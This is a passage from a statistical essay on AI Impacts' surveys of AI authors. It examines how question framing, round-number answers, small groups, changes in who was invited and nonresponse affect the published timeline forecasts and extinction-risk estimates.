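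The change from 2022 to 2023 is much better supported, because answers to both versions of the question moved in the same direction. Grace and colleagues also checked whether chance could explain each change, using Yuen's test, which compares averages after removing a portion of the highest and lowest answers so that a few answers of "never" cannot determine the result. This trimmed mean fell by 12.5 years for HLMI (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4, p = .0001) and by 37.5 years for FAOL (13 to 62, p = .0052). If only chance separated the two waves, differences this large would occur in about 1 in 10,000 comparisons for HLMI and 1 in 200 for FAOL. The tests cover only the fixed-probabilities half, because people in the other half never name a year for 50%.

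The two blocks of questions have different definitions, preambles and lead-in questions, so wording is unlikely to explain why both dates moved earlier. The agreement between the blocks is weaker evidence against causes that would affect both, such as a different mix of respondents or the changes AI Impacts made to the order and flow of the questionnaire in 2023.

The size of the change still differs between the two versions, at 13 years for HLMI and 48 for FAOL, but the changes are much closer as proportions of the time remaining. Between the 2022 and 2023 waves, the wait for HLMI fell by 37%, from 38 years to 24, and the wait for FAOL fell by 35%, from 142 years to 93. (A little of each fall is just the time that passed between the surveys.) From 2023 to 2024 the waits fell by 25% and 20%. So in recent waves the effect of the FAOL block has been closer to multiplying the wait by about four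 than to adding a fixed number of years. Since 2022 the framing effect has shrunk by almost half when measured in years, but has grown slightly when measured as a ratio, from 3.7 to 4.1.

Expressing the gap as a ratio doesn't make it consistent with 2016, when the expected wait for full automation of labor (FAOL) was 2.7 times the wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Over the next six years, the wait for HLMI became shorter and the wait for FAOL longer, so the ratio rose.

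### One date or two

Most readers see only the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 results. Seven of them reported a date for HLMI or FAOL; six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. AI Impacts' own announcements have had the same slant. When Grace presented the 2022 results, she led with 2059 for HLMI and admitted that she was "biasedly" leaving out the conceptually similar FAOL questions.

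Adamczewski proposes treating HLMI and FAOL as two framings of one question and combining them with equal weight. He also changed how the curves are fitted and averaged, and he recommends showing the range of the middle half of respondents. In the table, "original method" refers to his recalculation with gamma curves and averaged probabilities. For FAOL, this gives 2110, while Grace and colleagues report 2116.

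| 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The curve fitting matters least. A gamma curve has two parameters, so it generally cannot pass through three points, and some of the fits are bad. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Adamczewski used more flexible curves that match all three answers exactly, but the combined result hardly changed because most of the original fits were acceptable.

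Taking the median of the probabilities for each year, instead of the mean, changes the results a great deal. Suppose five respondents put the probability of FAOL by 2060 at 0%, 1%, 5%, 60% and 90%. The mean is about 31% and the median is 5%. For distant years the median is higher than the mean, because most respondents are close to certain and a few doubters pull the mean down. The median therefore produces a steeper curve, which makes the group look more confident. This is why the combined date for an 80% chance, 2103, comes before both of the separate dates, which could not happen if the two original curves were averaged. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement. He chose it mainly for convenience, because medians of years and medians of probabilities give the same curve.

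Combining HLMI and FAOL prevents people from picking the date they prefer, which is useful for a headline figure. But the combined number is less useful for tracking trends, because it would hide that answers to the two versions moved in opposite directions between 2016 and 2022. Adamczewski agrees that the separate results should stay available.

Changing the method partway through a series is even more dangerous. Comparing his 2073 for the 2023 wave with the 2042 reported for 2024 would show a drop of 31 years, most of it due to the analysis. He wrote that AI Impacts planned to use his code for later waves. AI Impacts evidently did not combine HLMI and FAOL in 2024, since their dates are separate, but it is unclear from the press accounts whether it kept the mean.

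The raw answers offer a rough check that doesn't depend on any of these choices. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the preprint on the first wave, lists median answers of 50, 100 and 200 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of FAOL. In 2023, the medians in the same format were 40, 70 and 100 years. Counting from the year of each survey, the year with a 50% chance moved from 2116 to 2093. That is 23 years earlier, compared with 20 years earlier on the fitted curves, so the fitting and averaging did not create the shift, although few people answered in 2016.

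### The risk questions in comparison

The direct extinction questions were also a split ballot, but their versions gave much closer results. In 2023, the share of respondents who answered 10% or more ranged only from 41% to 51%, and the medians were 5% or 10%. The timing questions can be compared on a similar scale by using only the people who gave probabilities, whose median for the next 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. The medians therefore differed by a factor of fifteen on two timing questions that should get about the same answer, but by no more than a factor of two on three risk questions that name somewhat different events.

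In the FAQ, Grace cites the similar answers to these questions and the long-run impact question as evidence that her main finding is robust. They do support a median of at least 5%, but the tests are narrow because the three direct versions differ by only a phrase or two, whereas the HLMI and FAOL blocks differ in definitions, instructions and preceding questions. Every respondent also answered the long-run impact question, which may have pulled the answers to all three versions towards the same number.

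A framing effect of 17 or 69 years also doesn't imply an equally large effect on the risk answers, because a date has no upper limit and can move a long way when opinions barely change. On the original method, the averaged FAOL curve takes 59 years to climb from 20% to 50% and then more than seven centuries to reach 80%. Where a curve is that flat, a shift of a few percentage points moves the date by decades, while the same shift in a risk estimate is still only a few percentage points.

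AI Impacts always asks for the risk as a probability, so the risk questions have no equivalent of the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities comparison. Other formats might change the answers a lot. In an experiment with college graduates, estimates of AI risk were far lower when the question included examples of low-probability events. AI Impacts has published the anonymized 2023 data, which would allow another test. Only about half of the respondents rated everyday concerns such as misinformation, so anyone could check whether those people then gave different answers about extinction.

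The wording of a risk question can distort trends if its effect changes over time, as the gap between HLMI and FAOL did. The medians show no such change between 2022 and 2023, but the 2022 groups were too small to rule out a considerable one.

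## Round numbers, small groups and chance

Respondents can answer the direct extinction questions with any percentage from 0 to 100, but most seem to choose a round number. A researcher who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely but not negligible has no calculation that favors 4% or 6% over 5%, and answering 6% would suggest false precision. Answers to survey questions about probabilities often cluster at multiples of 5 and 10. When they do, the median can stay at 5% through a large change in the answers and then jump to 10% after a small one.

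Rounding is visible in the summary figures that Grace and colleagues report, although they don't list how many people gave each answer. For the long-run impact question, they give 35 medians, one for each of five outcomes in each of seven overlapping groups (such as people in industry and people who studied in Asia). Of these medians, 32 are multiples of five, compared with about seven if respondents had used all whole numbers equally.

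On the same question, 57.8% of respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome a probability of at least 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%. About one in five therefore answered at least 5% but less than 10%, and most of them probably wrote exactly 5%. Splitting 100% among five outcomes encourages round numbers, so this is only indirect evidence about the extinction questions. Exact counts are available from the public 2023 data.

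### A median that moves in steps

If more than half of respondents answer at least 5% and hardly anyone answers 6% to 9%, the median stays at 5% until half answer 10% or more. On the general question in 2023, 47% of 1,321 people answered 10% or more. If about 40 people had answered 10% instead of 5%, the median would have doubled to 10%, but the mean would have risen by only 0.15 percentage points.

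The Harvard audience survey clearly shows that a median can change more than the answers behind it, because the same people answered twice. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of 89 people before and after a talk on AI risk. They chose among seven ranges instead of typing a number, so the median moves in steps, as it does when people give round numbers. It rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% using midpoints. But 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times, and the mean rose by only about six points.

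Comparisons within a wave have the same problem. On the direct questions in 2023, respondents who had studied in Asia had a median of 10%, and those who had studied in Europe or North America had a median of 5%. The groups may differ by only a few percentage points in how many people answered 10% or more, even though one median is twice the other. People in industry and academia both had a median of 5%, which could hide a difference just as large. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject had a median of 9%. Few people write 9%, so probably just under half of this group answered 10% or more.

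One remedy is to treat each round answer as a range. Someone who writes 5% might mean anything from 2.5% to 7.5%. If $B$ is the share of respondents below that range and $H$ the share inside it, an interpolated median is

$$m = 2.5 + 5 \times \frac{0.5 - B}{H}$$

On the long-run impact question in 2023, $B$ was roughly 0.422 and $H$ roughly 0.198, counting everyone from 5% to just under 10% as a 5%, which gives an interpolated median of 4.5%. If another 3% of respondents had written 5% instead of something lower, the ordinary median would still have been 5%, but the interpolated median would have risen to 4.9%. The interpolated median depends on what range an answer of 5% stands for, so it is more useful for trends than for levels. The share of respondents at 10% or more is simpler and moves smoothly, but it misses changes that don't cross 10%, such as answers rising from 10% to 50%.

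### The doubling between 2023 and 2024

Portfolio reports that the median on the general question doubled from 5% to 10%. For that to happen, the share of respondents who answered 10% or more only had to rise from 47% to about half. It may have risen further, but nobody can tell from the median.

The pooled answers to all three versions allow a better test. Weighting the 2023 shares by the number of answers gives

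$$\frac{0.47 \times 1321 + 0.51 \times 661 + 0.41 \times 655}{2637} = 46.5\%$$

In 2024 the pooled share was 51% of 1,489 people, 4.5 points higher. The standard error of the difference combines the sampling error of both waves:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.465 \times 0.535}{2637} + \frac{0.51 \times 0.49}{1489}} = 1.6 \text{ points}$$

The rise is therefore about 2.8 standard errors. If the waves differed only by chance, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about once in 180 comparisons. Because the published shares are rounded, the gap could be anywhere from 3.5 to 5.5 points, and the odds from about 1 in 30 to 1 in 1,500. Grace and colleagues had already used 10% as a cutoff for the 2023 results, so nobody chose it to make the 2024 rise look large.

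Portfolio doesn't report how many people got each version in 2024. A different mix from 2023's could shift the total, but the effect would be small. In 2023, half of the answers were to the general version and a quarter to each of the others. If each version had received a third of the answers, the pooled share would have been 46.3% instead of 46.5%. Even if half of the answers had been to the loss-of-control version, which drew the highest answers, the share would have been 47.5%. The mix alone could have produced 51% only if everybody had gotten that version.

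These shares also depend on whether they include answers of exactly 10%. If many people gave that answer, including or excluding them could change the shares a lot. Grace and colleagues describe the same results as "at least a 10% chance" in their abstract but "greater than 10%" in their section on extinction. If 51% had answered more than 10% to the loss-of-control version, its median would have been above 10%, but it was exactly 10%. The 2023 shares must therefore include people who answered 10%, as Portfolio's 2024 share does.

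The mean is a useful check because it doesn't move in steps. On the general question it rose 2.1 points, from 16.2% to 18.3%. Kauk (2026), *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gives a standard deviation of 23 points for the 2023 answers, a measure of how far they typically lie from the mean. The standard error of the 2023 mean is therefore 23 divided by the square root of 1,321, or 0.6 points. Portfolio gives neither the spread of the 2024 answers nor the number of people behind the mean. If the spread was similar and half of the respondents again got the general version, the standard error of the difference is about 1.1 points. The rise would then be about two standard errors, so it would be of borderline statistical significance.

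Three percent of respondents writing 10% instead of 5% would have been just enough to double the median, but that change alone would have raised the mean by only 0.15 points. The mean actually rose 14 times as much. Unless the rise was due to chance, high answers must also have become more common, though a few more would have been enough. According to Kauk, the middle 90% of the 2023 answers ran from 0% to 70%. One respondent in thirty answering 70% instead of 5% would account for the entire rise.

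So the answers probably did become somewhat more worried between the two samples, by more than chance alone would produce, whatever the reason.

The median may stay at 10% for some time. In 2024, 51% of respondents to the three versions gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. About a quarter therefore gave at least 10% but less than 25%, and many of them presumably gave exactly 10%. The median won't rise until half of respondents answer more than 10%, so it could still be 10% in a future wave even if concern had increased considerably.

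### How little the 2022 groups can show

The general question had only 149 answers in 2022, so a share near one half has a margin of about 8 points either way, compared with under 3 points in 2023. The margins below are about two standard errors. The last column gives the chance that a sample of this size has a median of 10% when the true median is 5%, assuming that 47% of all researchers would answer 10% or more.

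| Version and wave | Answers | Margin for a share near one half | Chance of a misleading 10% median |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, 2022 | 149 | ±8.0 points | 23% |
| Loss of control, 2022 | 162 | ±7.7 points | 22% |
| General, 2023 | 1,321 | ±2.7 points | 1% |
| Loss of control, 2023 | 661 | ±3.8 points | 6% |
| Within 100 years, 2023 | 655 | ±3.8 points | 6% |
| All three pooled, 2023 | 2,637 | ±1.9 points | 0.1% |
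| All three pooled, 2024 | 1,489 | ±2.5 points | 1% |

The 2022 median for the general question could therefore easily have been 10%. Journalists would then have reported a year later that researchers' estimate of extinction risk had halved, even if nobody's opinion had changed.

For the same reason, the unchanged median of 5% in 2022 and 2023 is weak evidence that opinion did not change. The margin for the difference between the two shares is about 8.5 points, so a rise or fall as large as the change between 2023 and 2024 could have gone unnoticed. The mean is also imprecise. If the 2022 answers were as spread out as those of 2023, the 2022 mean had a margin of 3.7 points either way, which is more than the mean rose from 2023 to 2024.

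Asking the question in several versions made each group smaller. AI Impacts could have given everyone the general version in 2022, but the survey would not then have shown that the loss-of-control wording gets different answers. Pooling the two versions used in both years would slightly reduce the 2022 margin, to 5.6 points. The long-run impact question is better for comparing 2022 with 2023 because AI Impacts gave it to everybody. It had 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, for margins of about 4 and 2 points.

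### Percentages or "1 in X"

Rounding changes an answer by a few percentage points at most, but the scale on which people answer may matter far more. For *Forecasting Existential Risk* (2023), Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute gave a group of college graduates examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then asked for estimates in the form "1 in X". According to Grace and colleagues, estimates of existential risk from AI were almost six orders of magnitude lower than under a different way of asking. A full six orders of magnitude would turn an answer of 5%, or 1 in 20, into 1 in 20 million.

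Both the examples and the "1 in X" format could have lowered the answers, and it is unclear how much each contributed. The lightning figure may have worked as an anchor, a number that people start from and then adjust too little. The format could matter by itself because it offers different round numbers. On a percentage scale, someone who wants to give an answer well below 5% will probably write 1% or 0%, whereas 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million are equally easy to write as odds.

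In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace doubts that researchers who answer 5% mean a tiny probability. She argues that someone who believed 0.0001% and felt obliged to give a whole number would enter 0% or 1%. She adds that if 5% meant less than 1%, it would be hard to say what 10% or 50% meant. She accepts that many answers of 0% and 1% might be better expressed as tiny fractions of a percent, but says this would hardly change the summary figures. She is right, because if 30% of respondents wrote 1% and meant practically zero, correcting their answers would lower the mean by 0.3 points and leave the median unchanged.

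This is a good argument against the idea that people round a tiny number up to 5%. It is weaker against the possibility that many people have no settled number and produce one to suit the scale they are shown. Such a respondent would sincerely answer either 5% or 1 in 20 million, depending on the question.

Grace also notes that when she wrote the FAQ in 2025, she knew of only one observation of the effect, and that even if it is real, the answers in odds are not necessarily more reliable. If it is real, she would expect people who think more about AI risk to come across other rare events and cut their estimates drastically, but researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher answers. Grace and colleagues point out that people may think about AI risk because it already worries them, so this comparison doesn't prove much. They also suggest that AI researchers'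 quantitative training may make them less susceptible to the effect than college graduates, but researchers' estimates of the wait for HLMI still differed twofold depending on whether they filled in years or probabilities.

The experiment is a serious reason for caution about the level of concern. The median researcher's answer is 5% on a percentage scale, but it could be much lower in odds. AI Impacts could test this by giving a random group of respondents the "1 in X" format, with and without the examples.

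Trends are more reliable than single results because AI Impacts has asked for percentages in every wave. Subtracting one wave's result from another would remove a constant error, but it wouldn't remove an exaggeration that grows with the answer. Suppose the scale makes every answer fifty times too high, and researchers' estimate goes from 0.1% to 0.2%. The survey would show a rise from 5% to 10%. The doubling would be real, but the rise of five percentage points would be fifty times too large.

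Differences in answer scales can distort comparisons between surveys. The two lowest ranges in the Harvard audience survey were "under 5%" and 5–20%, which the paper counts as 2.5% and 12.5%. Two people who would type 4% and 5% on AI Impacts' form would therefore count as 2.5% and 12.5% in the Harvard survey.

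## Who was invited

The margins of error so far apply when respondents are drawn at random from one fixed group, but AI Impacts draws from a different group in each wave. A survey's population is the group the survey team wants to learn about, here AI researchers. Its sampling frame is the list the team invites people from. Researchers who aren't on that list can't affect the result, however large the sample is.

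AI Impacts draws the ESPAI's invitees from people who published at certain venues in the year before the survey and whose email addresses it could find. This leaves out engineers who build AI systems without publishing, researchers who had no paper accepted that year, and specialists who publish only elsewhere, such as at the main computer vision or computational linguistics conferences. Each author gets one invitation, so a student with one paper counts as much as a professor with twenty. The term "AI authors", used in the 2023 paper's title, describes this group better than "AI researchers" or the "experts" of many headlines.

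### The list in each wave

| Wave | Venues | Papers from | Addresses invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | 2015 | fewer than about 2,350 (inferred below) |
| 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | 2021 | about 4,271, a random half of the authors |
| 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | 2022 | 20,066, of which 18,459 worked |
| 2024 | The same six | 2023 | 19,874, some of them by mistake |

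In 2023, Grace and colleagues added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR) to the list of venues. ICLR covers much the same research as NeurIPS and ICML, while AAAI and IJCAI are older conferences on AI in general. They say the larger list covered a wider range of specialties.

In 2022, AI Impacts invited only half of the authors because it split the addresses it had collected with another survey. It assigned authors to the two surveys at random, so this made the results less precise but did not bias them. The addresses came from the conference papers, other public data, and the records of two earlier surveys. Those records made people who had been publishing for years slightly easier to reach than newcomers.

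AI Impacts has published more detail about its 2023 search. It collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 92% of them, but 1,607 of the emails bounced or failed, so the invitations missed about 3,300 authors, or 15%. University addresses often stop working when students leave, so the missing authors probably include many who had just changed jobs. If 67% of the missing authors would have put the risk at 10% or more, compared with 47% of everyone else, including them would have raised the overall share by three points. An error like this doesn't affect the trend between surveys if it is the same size in each.

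### New venues, new people and new opinions

The average answer can change because AI Impacts adds venues, because different people publish at the same venues, or because researchers change their minds. Turnover can change the overall opinion of the field even if nobody changes their mind, but adding venues only changes who is surveyed, since the added authors were already in the field.

The 2016 and 2022 surveys drew on the same two venues, but with six years of turnover among the researchers publishing there. For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts added four venues, while the original two had only a year of turnover. A year later, the 2024 survey used the same six venues, but AI Impacts invited some people by mistake.

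### The check on the new venues

Grace and colleagues tested whether the new venues mattered. Of the 3,270 people who opened the 2023 survey, 1,895 (the paper's 58%) had published at NeurIPS or ICML and 1,375 had published only at the added venues. The total includes 492 people who answered nothing. Among the 1,895, a group of 529 had also published at one of the added venues within the same year.

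The two groups gave very similar dates. Their forecasts for when HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving differed by three months. Of the 38 milestones compared, 35 differed by less than seven months. The exceptions were telephone banking (just over a year), beating professional testers at all Atari games (four and a half years) and FAOL (six years, a small difference for a forecast 93 years out).

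The paper isn't quite clear about which groups it compares. The appendix describes a comparison between the two original venues and the four new ones, but the main text says that NeurIPS and ICML authors resembled the full sample. Those authors make up more than half of the full sample, so comparing them with it would show only about 42% of the difference between the two sets of venues. In that case, the HLMI gap between the two sets would be seven months instead of three, which is still very small.

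A more serious limitation is that all 38 comparisons concern dates. The paper gives no risk answers by venue, so the check doesn't directly cover the fall from 48% to 38% on the long-run impact question. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace notes that answers on existential risk stayed similar after the expansion, but comparing one wave with another can't separate the effect of the new venues from everything else that changed.

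Arithmetic gives some idea of what the new venues would have to explain. If NeurIPS and ICML authors had stayed at 48%, and they made up 58% of respondents, the other authors would have had to be at about 24% to bring the total down to 38%:

$$0.58 \times 48 + 0.42 \times 24 \approx 38$$

Two overlapping groups with nearly identical timelines are unlikely to differ by a factor of two on risk. The new venues could more plausibly explain a small part of the fall. If their authors were five points less worried than NeurIPS and ICML authors, adding them would have lowered the total by two points.

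AI Impacts could remove the effect of the new venues by publishing the 2023 risk answers of NeurIPS and ICML authors alone and comparing them with the 2022 results. This would not remove the effect of turnover within the two conferences. The existing check does not remove it either, because it compares groups of 2023 authors with each other, not with authors from an earlier year.

### Six years at the same two conferences

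Turnover matters most for the comparison between 2016 and 2022. Grace says in the FAQ that the response rate in 2016 was somewhat higher than the 15% of 2023. Since 352 people responded in 2016, AI Impacts invited at most about 2,350. In 2022, it contacted 4,271 people, half of the authors it could reach from the same two conferences, so the full list had about 8,500 names. If AI Impacts invited everyone it could reach in 2016, the list was at least three and a half times as long six years later.

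At least seven in ten of the authors eligible in 2022 had not been invited in 2016. Even if everyone on the 2016 list had still been publishing at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, they would have made up at most 28% of the new list. The true proportion of new authors must be higher, since some of the earlier ones will have retired, moved into other work or not had a paper accepted that year.

In the 2023 wave, the median respondent had spent five years in the area of AI they had worked in longest, so they started there around 2018, two years after the first wave.

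With this much turnover, survey results can change a lot without anyone changing their mind. Suppose researchers from the 2016 list made up 28% of respondents in 2022 and still gave "extremely bad" an average of 9%. An average of about 16% among newcomers would then produce the published mean of 14%. The share of respondents who want society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% to 68% between the two waves. If that share stayed at 49% among the earlier group, a share of 75% among newcomers would explain the whole rise.

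It is equally possible that newcomers and established researchers held the same views and became more worried together. The published averages fit both explanations. AI Impacts designed its matched panel of earlier respondents to distinguish between these explanations, but its page on the 2022 survey describes the panel without giving its results.

### Restoring the old mix

A technique called reweighting can separate a change in the makeup of a sample from a change in opinion. Divide respondents into groups, let $w_{g,t}$ be group $g$'s share of the sample in wave $t$, and let $y_{g,t}$ be that group's average answer. The published average is

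$$\bar y_t = \sum_g w_{g,t}\,y_{g,t}$$

and the change between two waves splits into two parts:

$$\bar y_2-\bar y_1=\sum_g w_{g,1}\,(y_{g,2}-y_{g,1})+\sum_g (w_{g,2}-w_{g,1})\,y_{g,2}$$

The first sum is the change in opinion within the groups, with the old mix held fixed. The second is the effect of the change in mix.

In the following invented example, respondents who did their undergraduate studies in Asia are more worried than the others, and neither group's opinion changes.

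| | Studied in Asia | Studied elsewhere | Whole sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the sample, first wave | 30% | 70% | |
| Share of the sample, second wave | 50% | 50% | |
| Put the risk at 10% or more, both waves | 60% | 40% | 46%, then 50% |
| Second wave with the old mix restored | 60% | 40% | 46% |

The published figure rises by four points, enough, by the calculations above, to double the median from 5% to 10%. The rise disappears if an analyst restores the old mix by counting each respondent from the Asian group as 0.6 of a person (30 divided by 50) and each of the others as 1.4 (70 divided by 50).

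Opinion and the mix of groups usually change at the same time. Suppose the two groups had moved to 62% and 43% in the second wave. The published figure would be 52.5%, a rise of 6.5 points. With the old mix, it would be 48.7%, so 2.7 points of the rise come from the change in opinion and 3.8 from the change in mix.

Reweighting makes a sample less informative because the weights are unequal. If half of 1,000 respondents get a weight of 0.6 and the other half get 1.4, the sample is only about as informative as 860 equally weighted respondents. Reweighting also corrects only for characteristics that the survey records. For example, if respondents who studied in Asia work on language models more often in the later wave than in the earlier one, and the survey doesn't record this, the weights won't correct for it.

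### How much region and career stage could matter

In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 waves of the ESPAI, respondents who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who had studied in North America. In 2023 they expected it 11 years sooner than everyone else combined, and they made up 39% of respondents to the HLMI question whose region is known. Their median was also higher on the direct extinction questions, but on the long-run impact question the median for "extremely bad" was 5% in every region.

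On these figures, if the proportion of respondents who had studied in Asia rose by ten percentage points, the expected date of HLMI would come about one year closer. Going from a sample in which nobody had studied in Asia to one in which everybody had would move the date by only about 11 years, so the regional mix cannot have produced the 13-year change between 2022 and 2023.

The limit is less exact for the rise in concern between 2023 and 2024 because Grace and colleagues report the regional difference only as medians, which exaggerate small differences. If respondents who had studied in Asia were ten percentage points more likely than others to put the risk at 10% or more, their share of the sample would have had to grow from 39% to 84% to produce the whole pooled rise of 4.5 points. That is hardly possible in fourteen months. An increase of ten percentage points in their share is easier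 to imagine and would have added one point to the pooled figure.

Career stage has an even smaller effect. Grace and colleagues report how many respondents gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 5%, and the figure barely depends on how often other researchers cite them. It does decline with time in the field:

| 2023 respondents | Gave "extremely bad" at least 5% |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 57.8% |
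| At least 5 years in their current field | 54.4% |
| At least 10 years | 51.4% |
| At least 20 years | 48.0% |

If about half of the respondents had at least five years' experience, as the median of five years suggests, the figure for the others must have been roughly 61%. Surveying a conference with more newcomers would therefore show somewhat more concern. But because the gap between the groups is seven points, raising the share of newcomers from 50% to 60% would add less than one point to the overall figure.

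Small effects can still add up over a long interval, particularly if the newcomers are both younger and more often educated in Asia. AI Impacts recorded region of study in each of the first three waves, so it could reweight all of them to the 2016 mix of regions. The comparison would be imprecise because the 2016 sample was small, but it would show roughly how much of the change since then comes from a different mix of respondents.

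### The people invited by mistake in 2024

In the fourth wave, 472 responses (23%) came from people AI Impacts had invited by mistake. Portfolio doesn't explain the mistake or report whether it also occurred in earlier waves, and both matter for the comparison with 2023.

If people invited by mistake were as likely to respond as actual authors, about 4,600 of the 19,874 invitations went to the wrong people and 15,300 to actual authors. A year earlier, AI Impacts had collected 21,800 names at the same six venues. Unless the number of authors at those venues had fallen, the 2024 invitations missed at least 30% of eligible authors, about twice the proportion missed in the previous wave.

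Whether that biased the result depends on the kind of mistake, and both explanations here are guesses. AI Impacts looks for addresses outside the papers themselves, so it could have found a different person with the same name. This would mostly have affected authors with common names. Many Chinese and Korean surnames are very common, so the list might have missed a disproportionate number of authors who had studied in Asia. That group's median on the extinction questions was higher in 2023, so the published 2024 figures would then understate concern slightly. Alternatively, the list might have included people who had published in a different year. Removing their answers would not bias the result, as long as AI Impacts had also invited the correct authors.

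An undetected mistake of the same kind in 2023 would be more of a problem, because the 2023 results would still include people who didn't belong there. For this to account for the whole pooled rise from 46.5% to 51%, eligible respondents would have had to be at 51% already in 2023. If 23% of the 2023 respondents were also there by mistake, only about 31% of them could have answered 10% or more:

$$0.77 \times 51 + 0.23 \times 31 \approx 46.5$$

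So the wrongly invited people would have had to be some twenty points less worried than the authors. That seems unlikely if they were mostly other AI researchers, and more likely if they worked in unrelated fields. AI Impacts could test this by reporting the 2024 answers of the 472 people it removed. If those answers resemble the other 1,580, it makes little difference whether earlier waves contained the same mistake.

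### Researchers who stop publishing

Portfolio also reports a concern from the team behind the 2024 wave that the sample probably contains too few researchers from frontier AI companies, which build the most capable systems. These companies publish less and less at the six venues, so their researchers drop out of the sampling frame while still working in the field. The frame can therefore change even when the makeup of the profession stays the same.

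The effect on the results depends on how these researchers' views differ from those of other authors. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more skeptical than the company researchers that progress would become explosive. The size of that difference cannot be estimated from 25 prominent people, and Field and colleagues asked about rapid progress rather than the probability of extinction.

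If the difference is real, losing company authors should make respondents in later waves look more skeptical about rapid progress. But the forecast date for HLMI moved five years closer between 2023 and 2024, so the loss cannot explain that change and may have hidden part of it. The likely effect on the risk figures is less clear, even though industry and academia had matching medians in 2023, because "industry" includes many companies that build nothing near the frontier.

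A change in a small group's share of the sample also has a limited effect on a trend. Suppose researchers at frontier companies fell from 6% of the sample to 3%, and 70% of them put the risk at 10% or more, compared with 50% of everyone else. The share of all respondents who put the risk at 10% or more would fall by 0.6 percentage points.

The loss matters far more to a reader who wants to know what the people building the most capable systems think. Reweighting cannot help much, because the few who still publish may differ from colleagues whose work stays secret, and a company whose researchers have all disappeared from the list has no answers to reweight. AI Impacts could instead invite people named as contributors in the companies' own technical reports. It would have to publish their answers separately, because adding them to the main sample would change the sampling frame again.

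## Who answered

In every wave of the ESPAI, most of the people AI Impacts invited did not respond. If their opinions differ from those of the respondents, the published figures have nonresponse bias.

| Wave | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Finished, as a share of those who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | about 21% | not found |
| 2022 | 4,271 | 738 | 17% | 73% |
| 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% | 95% |
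| 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 | about 10% | not found |

The 2016 figures come from the paper on that wave, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They show an invitation list well below the ceiling of 2,350 calculated earlier, so even more of the 2022 list was new. AI Impacts counts anyone who answered at least one question as a respondent. Its 2023 rate excludes the 1,607 addresses that failed, and including them would lower it to 14%. The 2024 rate matches the "about a tenth" that SMARTmania reports, but it is unclear whether the 19,874 invitations include failed addresses, so the fall between the last two waves could be four or five percentage points.

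Whether a 15% response rate is low depends on the comparison. Grace and colleagues cite a 2003 analysis of 199 online surveys, which had a median response rate of 26%. By that analysis, a survey sent to more than 20,000 people could expect about 10%, but some leading medical journals ask for at least 60%. The comparison with other online surveys suggests that AI Impacts did about as well as other teams at getting responses, but it doesn't show that the people who responded hold the same views as those who didn't.

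### What a low response rate permits

Let $r$ be the response rate, $\bar y_R$ the average answer of respondents and $\bar y_N$ the average that non-respondents would have given. The average for everyone invited is $r\bar y_R + (1-r)\bar y_N$. Subtracting this from the respondents' average gives the bias:

$$\text{bias} = (1-r)\,(\bar y_R-\bar y_N)$$

The same formula applies to percentages. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome a probability of at least 10%. If 38% of non-respondents would have done the same, the bias is zero, however few people answered. If only 28% would have, the published figure is 0.85 × 10 = 8.5 percentage points too high. With a response rate of 60%, the same difference in opinion would have caused an error of 4 percentage points.

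The response rate is only one of the two factors that determine nonresponse bias, and research on other surveys suggests that it is a poor guide to the size of that bias. Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva (2008), in *The Impact of Nonresponse Rates on Nonresponse Bias*, collected 59 studies that could estimate the bias independently, for example from administrative records. The response rate explained little of the variation in bias, and some questions could be badly biased while others in the same survey were not. Scott Keeter and colleagues (2000), in *Consequences of Reducing Nonresponse in a National Telephone Survey*, ran the same American poll twice, once quickly and once with eight weeks of persistent calling. The response rates were 36% and 61%, but the results differed by about two percentage points on average across 91 comparisons.

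These findings are only partly reassuring, because most of the surveys behind them were of the general public and had much higher response rates than the ESPAI. If bias varies from question to question, the risk answers could also be biased even though the timing answers seem not to be.

Without any assumption about the people who didn't answer, the 2023 data show only that between about 6% and 91% of the researchers invited would have put "extremely bad" at 10% or more. The lower limit assumes that none of the people who didn't answer would have put it that high (0.15 × 38%), and the upper limit assumes that all of them would have (6% plus 85%). The gap between these limits always equals the share of people who didn't answer. Even a response rate of 60%, the medical journals' threshold, would have left a range from 23% to 63%.

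Neither limit is believable. The lower one requires every worried researcher on the list to have replied. But any narrower range depends on an assumption about the 85% who did not reply, and it helps to state that assumption.

### How much likelier worried researchers are to answer

Call researchers "concerned" if they would give the outcome a probability of at least 10%, and let the true share of concerned researchers be $q$. Suppose a proportion $a$ of the unconcerned answer the survey and a proportion $ka$ of the concerned do. The number $k$, the relative response propensity, is how many times likelier the concerned are to answer. Among respondents, the ratio of concerned to unconcerned people is then

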